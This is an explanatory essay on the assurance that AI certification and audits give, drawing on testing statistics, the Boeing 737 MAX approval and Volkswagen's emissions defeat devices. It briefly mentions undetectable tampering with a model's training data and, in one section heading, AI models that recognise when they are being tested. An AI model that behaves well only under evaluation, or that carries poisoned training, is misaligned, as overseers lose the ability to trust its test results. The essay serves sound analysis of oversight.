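# Do government safety certification and audits of AI systems give real assurance?

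## What a safety certificate claims and how to tell whether it means anything

In safety certification, someone other than a product's maker examines the product, or the maker, and states in writing that it meets certain requirements. Industries such as aviation and medicine have relied on certification, audits and official approval for decades, and governments are now applying all three to artificial intelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical AI programs may go on sale. New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit of certain hiring software. The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to show that they meet its rules. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

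People disagree about whether government safety certification keeps dangerous AI systems away from the public or mostly makes them look safe. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from the word "certified", which people use for several procedures and several quite different promises.

### One product, five procedures

Certification is a written statement by a body other than the maker that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. For example, a company might build a program that reads chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. It hires an outside firm to compare its practices with a published standard, and the firm issues a certificate. To do this work with any authority, the firm must first be accredited, which means that a national body has examined the firm, though not the X-ray program, and recognised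 it as competent and independent.

After using the program for a year, a hospital asks outsiders to check the program's error rates for men and women, or for old and new scanners, against criteria fixed in advance. This is an audit, an examination against stated criteria that ends in a report. The report itself neither permits nor forbids anything. Audits also vary widely in depth, and some proposals would grade AI audits by the level of assurance they give.

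The company needs the FDA's agreement to sell the program in the United States. This is approval, the permission a product needs from a public authority, or a body acting for it, before it can be sold or used. In the European Union, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which means showing that the product meets the legal requirements. The maker can do this check itself for some products, but must otherwise go to a notified body, usually a private company that an EU state has designated for the task. In much of this work, the maker chooses and pays its examiner, which is known as the auditee-pays model.

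### What the certifier vouches for

In any of these procedures, the examiner may be vouching for one of three things. The weakest claim is that the paperwork is complete, meaning the company has submitted a risk analysis, a description of its training data and test results. A stronger claim is that the company follows its own procedures, so that engineers review each change and log each complaint as their manual requires. The strongest is that the product is safe, for example that the program misses no more than a stated share of collapsed lungs in hospitals like the ones that will use it. The first two claims don't establish the third, because a complete file can describe a program that misses half of all collapsed lungs, and a company can follow every step of a poor manual.

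Buyers tend to think a certificate claims more than it does. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, covers how an organisation governs its AI work, so a company can be certified under it without anyone outside having tested its models. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, records a similar complaint that the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, an American trade union body, made in a comment to the agency. The institute wrote that certifications generally establish only that development followed a promised set of guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposed a partial remedy. Because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, anyone who calls a system dependable should state exactly what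 they are claiming.

Checks on procedure can still catch problems that tests of the finished product miss. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can tamper with a model's training data in ways that nobody can detect without inspecting the data and the training. The paper compares AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because examining the end product does not reveal whether it is safe. Evidence about procedure can therefore support a claim about safety, but how much support it gives is an empirical question, and often nobody has measured it.

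### Four questions

Any scheme should be judged first on *detection*, which is whether it finds dangerous systems. A dangerous or non-compliant system that gets through is a false pass. A separate test is *information*, which is whether systems that pass fail less often in use than other systems do. An examiner who decided by coin toss would stop half the dangerous systems, but a buyer would learn nothing from a pass.

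Another question is how certification affects makers' *behaviour*. They may build more safely because they know an examination is coming, in which case even a mediocre examiner does some good. They may also put their effort into whatever the examiner looks at and neglect the rest. The remaining question, *consequence*, is whether a bad result stops or changes a release. This applies after the sale too, since regulators in some fields practise post-market surveillance, which means they watch for failures in use and can order changes or recalls.

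Suppose that one AI system in ten is dangerous and that the examiner passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. The chance that a passing system is safe then depends on how many of the 100 dangerous systems the examiner catches.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is dangerous |
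|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

Suppose 1,000 makers each submit one AI system for certification, and one system in ten is dangerous. If the examiner fails 5% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones, 950 makers receive a certificate, but it gives buyers no information because one certified system in ten is still dangerous. The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a certified system is dangerous equal the odds before the examination (here 1 to 9) multiplied by the share of dangerous systems that pass and divided by the share of safe systems that pass. When those two shares are equal, the odds don't change. If the examiner catches half the dangerous systems and still fails 5% of the safe ones, about one certified system in eighteen is dangerous.

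The examination's effect on companies' behaviour and the consequences of failing it change different parts of the calculation. If fear of the examination makes companies so careful that only one system in a hundred is dangerous, then 99% of certified systems are safe even with the examiner who catches 5%. The certificate would still not help anyone choose between a certified product and an uncertified one built with equal care. And if companies may release systems that failed, all 100 dangerous systems can reach the public, however accurate the examiner is. If the best examiner in the table can block releases, only five dangerous systems get through, but 45 safe ones are refused.

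Outsiders seldom know which row of the table applies to them. To find out, someone has to learn which systems were dangerous independently of the original examination. They can submit systems they know are faulty, have a second examiner repeat the work, or wait for accidents.

### How much a clean test can prove

A run of tests is the most direct evidence an examiner can gather, but the number of trials limits what even a perfect run can prove. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

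If an AI system gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its true rate of dangerous answers is about 0.3%, or one in 333, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are not enough to establish that. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 95% of the time.

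*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated the corresponding distance for driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Because a fleet is unlikely to avoid all deaths, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. It would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

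Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since come close to the smaller figure of 275 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Much of that distance came from carrying passengers, so it could not have informed a decision on whether to let the cars carry them. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must count this one too, which raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

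Human drivers are involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so for injuries the same formula gives about 4 million miles without an injury. Testing works well for common harms but poorly for rare ones, which include most catastrophes.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software a generation ago. The most critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that this still leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance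 of failure on a ten-hour mission. A tester would expect to run one copy of that system for more than a million years before seeing it fail. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. One is to test, repair each fault as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six repairs. If the trend held perfectly, 23 repairs would bring the program to the required rate. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining fault appears more rarely than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between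 failures less than four times as long.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, the vote would correct nearly every error. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. The versions in a real aircraft could be an exception, but Butler and Finelli showed that checking this takes as much testing as the method was meant to save. Even a hundred years without a joint failure would not prove independence, because a system a few hundred times worse than calculated could easily have the same record.

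Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must have watched for a billion hours or had strong grounds for confidence at the outset. A good development process might supply such grounds, but a record of past successes adds little. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. They also stressed that test results carry over only to conditions like those of the test.

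Very reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that for years reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but they argue that nobody could have shown this beforehand by testing. Certifiers instead asked for good engineering practice. *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says, roughly, that DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, was applied to rules requiring a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, and the certifier therefore accepted other, insufficient evidence. So where the stakes are highest, a statement about procedure replaces a statement about safety. Some engineers conclude from the same mathematics that the standard was right not to demand proof, since proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject this, partly because the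 industry had collected so little evidence on whether the recommended practices work.

Cheaper computing has eased one part of the limit since 1993. An examiner can now run millions of simulated tests, and for a chatbot three million clean ones would lower the upper bound to one in a million. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up and the method of judging answers can be trusted, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011. If an automatic grader misses half of all dangerous answers, the bound becomes 6/n instead of 3/n. If the test questions leave out something that real users do, the bound can't be corrected for it, because the tests provide no data on it.

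### The case against outside examiners, and the case for them

The best-known sceptic is Michael Power, a British accounting scholar. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of British public life. Auditors could rarely inspect the work, so they inspected the organisation's internal controls, and organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Power argued that auditing became largely a ritual that produced comfort, and that scandals usually led to calls for more of it. If he is right, nobody will examine the X-rays when the X-ray program is audited. The auditor will read the complaints log, and the company will learn to keep that log immaculate.

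Power's argument applies less to an examiner who runs the product and counts its errors. But the aviation engineers found that this kind of testing is inadequate when failures are rare and catastrophic, so in those cases the certifier has to rely on the sort of evidence Power distrusted.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu make a narrower criticism of AI audits, which they call "audit-washing" and develop in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* and in a law review article. NTIA summarizes it as the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's characteristics, performance or risks. On this argument, a bad audit can be worse than none, because customers and regulators stop asking questions they would otherwise have asked. Better criteria might cure audit-washing, whereas the ritual Power describes can arise even when everyone involved is conscientious. NTIA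 heard these objections, along with complaints about checklists and industry capture, and still recommended that the government require audits of designated high-risk AI systems.

One reason to recommend outside audits is that AI makers have money at stake and would otherwise be judging themselves. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a figure that rests on the company's own estimate of how humans would have driven the same streets. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such company dashboards can serve as public relations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research arm of American car insurers, studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Clubic. It also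 found that in Austin the cars' overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute broadly confirmed Waymo's figure, and its finding is stronger evidence than the company's word because the institute was free to publish the Austin result.

The other reason is confidentiality. Companies hold much of the evidence about their AI systems, such as training data, internal test results and records of known faults, and may have legitimate reasons to keep it private. Manheim and colleagues point to financial auditing, where outside auditors see a company's internal records and report on them without publishing them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing" and that outside auditing is better but needs credible standards. Farley and Lansang (2025),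 writing in Harvard's law and technology journal, propose that governments mandate the audits and that professional auditors carry them out to established standards, under official oversight.

If the evidence is confidential, however, the public also cannot check whether the auditor assessed it properly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), drawing on later work by Power, says that auditing depends on professionalism, the auditor's independence and trust in the surrounding institutions. Financial auditors had generations to build these, and people still dispute how well they succeeded.

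## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

Official certification has a longer and better record in aviation than almost anywhere else. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American airliner's design before the maker can deliver it, and for decades regulators in other countries largely accepted its judgement. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in the following two years, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The FAA had approved that software without fully understanding it.

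### How the FAA approves an aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of certificate. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the maker's ability to keep building to that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply. It then proposes how to show that the aircraft meets each rule, and runs the tests and analyses. For every rule, someone must make a "finding of compliance", a formal judgement that the evidence is good enough. Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX model in June 2012, and the process took almost five years.

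The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing type certificate. In such cases, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires a new assessment only of the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but didn't deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how pilots would cope.

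Through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a unit inside Boeing make many of the findings of compliance and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, but they must represent the FAA while they do this work. A dedicated FAA office makes some findings itself and supervises the rest. Delegation therefore goes further than the auditee-pays model, because the examiner works for the company being examined.

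Regulators have practical reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. The people who designed a new system also usually know it best. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. However, on the MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the findings while its oversight office was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft.

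The delegates' independence was also in doubt. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, at the height of the MAX work, and 39% of those who answered said they perceived "undue pressure". A whistleblower gave the survey to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its investigation's findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsher than the other official accounts but draws on internal Boeing documents and interviews that the others mostly lack.

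### How MCAS got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some conditions they tended to pitch the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responds to a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

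Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely make. Its engineers had to rate the severity of an unintended activation as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The more severe the rating, the more protection the design needs. FAA rules forbid any design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, according to a 2019 safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

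A rating that low made sense only if pilots would recognise and correct the problem quickly. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents.

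Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. The discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million across Southwest's firm orders and options. In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because the FAA might demand more certification work and training for a new function. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this.

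The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its reading from only one of them. In 2015 another of these employees asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing kept the design.

The largest change came in March 2016, when two senior managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser further, because Boeing needed better handling near a stall at low speed. *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Dominic Gates, *Seattle Times*, 2019) reported that the limit rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees per activation. *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max* (Jack Nicas and colleagues, *New York Times*, 2019) added that the original version also needed a high G-force reading before it would act. The new version did not, so one faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger system.

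Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of MCAS failed. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the change, later told the committee that he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Prosecutors later charged the technical pilot with deceiving the agency, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training without a simulator session, which it expected to take about two hours.

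How much of this was concealment is still disputed. The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline in June 2020, and AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) stresses its finding that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the stronger MCAS. But Courthouse News, reporting on the same timeline, notes that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes but the engineers responsible for certification did not. The FAA had chosen to focus on the engines and landing gear, which it considered riskier, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. So the FAA missed the danger partly because Boeing didn't report it and partly because the agency didn't pass on or pursue what its own staff knew.

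The DOT Office of Inspector General's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had already pointed out that the process was followed, in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, and said that its underlying assumptions needed to be re-examined. Their Democratic colleagues thought that the system was broken if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. Both sides accepted that the MAX had been certified as compliant, but they disagreed about how badly that reflected on the certification process.

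### The months between the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log.

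Nine days after the crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own. An early draft named MCAS, but the final version left it out. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

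That decision looks less reckless when the estimate is spread over time. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, with fewer at first while the fleet was small, so the expected number in the few months needed for a fix was well below one. But the estimate depended on its assumptions, and the FAA had new reason to doubt Boeing's analysis because Boeing told the agency that same month that it had not reassessed MCAS for failures after the 2016 redesign. The FAA decided that this broke no rule.

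On 10 March 2019 an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. FAA officials themselves decided to wait, so delegation can't explain the delay. Nine months after the second crash, the agency's head of aviation safety told congressional investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the December estimate.

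FAA managers also overruled their own specialists on issues that Boeing's delegates had not hidden. Boeing wanted to remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting approval. The FAA's oversight office saw a risk and refused the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and management reversed the refusal a week later. One FAA official told the committee that Boeing was gaming the system, because by then it could argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars.

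### Reform, a missing set of bolts, and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and lets the FAA approve or reject the individual employees who act on its behalf. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions closely match the MCAS failures. Two months later, the inspector general still concluded that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

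The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to protect members from interference. The panel thought this had helped, but found that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and on whom to lay off first.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The work wasn't checked because nobody had recorded the removal. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the agency had failed to make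 Boeing fix repeated problems with its procedure for removing parts.

Delegation of the final certificate played no part in this accident. The FAA had taken back issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so an FAA inspector, not a Boeing employee, had certified the aircraft with the missing bolts. Final inspection by a government official is a weak defence against a fault hidden behind a cabin wall. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections. When the FAA examined MAX production more closely for six weeks after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product audits, the *New York Times* reported in March 2024.

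Boeing has since regained the authority it lost. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the FAA, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Boeing would issue the certificates for all of them from 20 July. This authority covers finished aircraft. Boeing still needs the FAA's approval for new designs, although its own staff make many of the findings that support that approval.

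The alternating weeks allowed a rare direct comparison of a delegated examiner with a public one on the same product. The FAA (2026) says that it saw "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. This is better evidence than the agency had when it first tried to hand back the authority, in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind that attempt, and that the 787 decision relied on three inspections. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and similar findings could mean that both examiners miss the same faults, as the FAA's did with the door plug. The comparison also does not cover delegated design work, which failed to catch the flaws in MCAS.

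### Does certification explain why flying is so safe?

The best evidence in the FAA's favour is the long fall in airline deaths. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
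| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. American airlines did better still. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted one passenger death in the United States in more than ten years up to 2019, and credited certification with a major role. In January 2025, however, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Flying kept getting safer after the FAA created the ODA programme in 2005 and Boeing received its own authorisation in 2009, which weakens the simplest argument against delegation.

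It is hard to say how much of this fall was due to certification. Airliners needed type certificates throughout the period, so the requirement alone can't explain the fall, though stricter rules might explain part of it. Pilot training, air traffic control and cockpit warnings of nearby terrain all improved in the same decades. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk is many times higher in some countries than in others, even though airlines around the world fly much the same certified models. Differences in how airlines operate aircraft and how governments oversee them must account for much of that gap.

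John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, offers a different explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). Testing can't confirm that an airliner meets the required failure rates, yet airliners come close to meeting them. Downer attributes this to makers changing their designs slowly, so that each new model inherits most of its parts and principles from aircraft with millions of flights behind them. Those flights expose rare faults, investigators study each serious accident in depth, and engineers correct the design. On this view, the FAA can trust a new airliner mainly because it resembles older ones, and the calculations in the certification file add much less assurance than they appear to.

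The 787's battery is a good test of this because it was one of the aircraft's new features. Before certification, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. By early 2013, according to the NTSB, there had been two serious battery failures in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the estimated rate. The FAA grounded the aircraft before anyone died. The MAX also fits the pattern. Most of the aircraft was old and well proven, and the fatal flaw was in a new function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the function's design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough checking.

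The Boeing 777 is evidence against Downer's theory. It was a new design when it entered service in 1995, with computer-controlled flight systems that no earlier Boeing airliner had used, and it flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. Downer can fairly reply that Airbus and military aircraft had already tried those systems, but this reply makes his theory hard to refute, since almost any successful innovation has some predecessor.

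Certification also supports the process that Downer describes. When investigators find a fault in an aircraft model, the FAA can order every American operator to fix it, and the cost of approving a new design gives manufacturers a reason to keep the old one. But keeping an old design can be dangerous. The MAX lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings because the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to a 737 would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

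AI systems meet Downer's conditions unevenly. The first is that designs change slowly. A program that reads X-rays and stays the same for years comes fairly close to meeting it. Frontier models fall far short, because developers replace them within months and retraining can change a model's behaviour in areas the developers didn't mean to alter. Service experience is plentiful, since a popular chatbot answers more requests in a day than the world's airlines make flights in a year. But much of that experience loses its value when a new model arrives, and many harmful answers, unlike plane crashes, leave no obvious evidence. Thorough investigation is largely missing. The NTSB can investigate crashes of driverless cars, but no public body with its powers routinely investigates other AI failures.

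Even if AI developers met all three conditions, they would still learn about rare failures only after they happened. Boeing fixed MCAS only after two crashes, and if an AI system's worst failure could kill far more people than an air crash, a regulator can't wait for one to happen before acting. Downer makes a similar point about nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up an operating record like an airliner's, and whose accidents do too much harm to serve as lessons. A regulator certifying frontier models against catastrophic failure would be in a position closer to a nuclear regulator's than to the FAA's.

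## Diesel cars and AI models that recognise the test

The FAA misjudged MCAS partly because it relied on analyses written by Boeing staff. Regulators of car exhaust had seemingly better evidence, because they could measure a car's emissions in a laboratory. Yet for seven model years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official test but emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory's instruments worked properly, but Volkswagen had programmed the cars to run cleanly only during tests.

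### A test that every manufacturer knew in advance

Nitrogen oxides inflame the lungs and help to form smog, so governments limit how much a car may emit. To check a new model, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse the exhaust. The technician follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, second by second. The European sequence, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted about 20 minutes. The American procedure used different speeds, but it was also fixed and public.

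A fixed test makes results comparable because traffic and weather don't affect them. Engineers also know exactly which conditions count. Cleaner exhaust costs money, and slides from CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's engine research centre, describe how manufacturers balance emissions against running costs, engine costs and warranty claims. A company that needs clean exhaust only during one short, known test can save money the rest of the time.

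Volkswagen's software used several of the car's own readings to recognise the federal test procedure, according to a violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars turned their full emissions controls on only during the test, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

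The United States checked manufacturers' results more closely than Europe did. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015), a research organisation, found that American regulators repeated the test on about 15% of vehicles, examined cars already in use, and could demand tests of cars taken straight from the assembly line. European authorities ran no such repeat tests, and only some countries checked cars in use, with no legal consequences. But the extra American checks missed Volkswagen's software too, because they relied mainly on the same laboratory procedure, which the software could recognise however many cars were tested.

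### Three cars on Californian roads

The discovery came from a small research contract. The ICCT asked West Virginia University to measure exhaust from European diesel cars sold in the United States while they were driven normally. According to CAFEE's slides, the university proposed a budget of $193,662 with several options and received about $69,387.

Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three cars with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers that travels in the car. They drove set routes in California, chosen to cover the varied conditions around its large cities. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). Two of the cars also went through the laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's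 air regulator.

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

After the university's report came out in May 2014, CARB and the EPA pressed Volkswagen to explain the figures and refused to certify its 2016 diesel models until it did. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that three generations of the company's diesels had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests. CARB announced that the EPA's allegations covered roughly 482,000 American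 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, and Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million. The EPA says that emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

Official testing therefore did not detect this fault, but the power to refuse approval did make the company talk. Outside researchers can't be relied on to find the next one. CAFEE said in its own slides that serendipity "played a major role", and the cars had been on sale for years before anyone funded the university's tests.

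### Europe moves the test onto the road

Volkswagen's software was an extreme case of a wider problem. ICCT (2014) had already collected road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars on 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours of driving. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the limit in Euro 6, the European standard of the time. Engineers can tune a car for the laboratory's speeds and temperatures without writing software to recognise the test, so the gap doesn't prove that every manufacturer cheated, but people breathe the same exhaust in either case.

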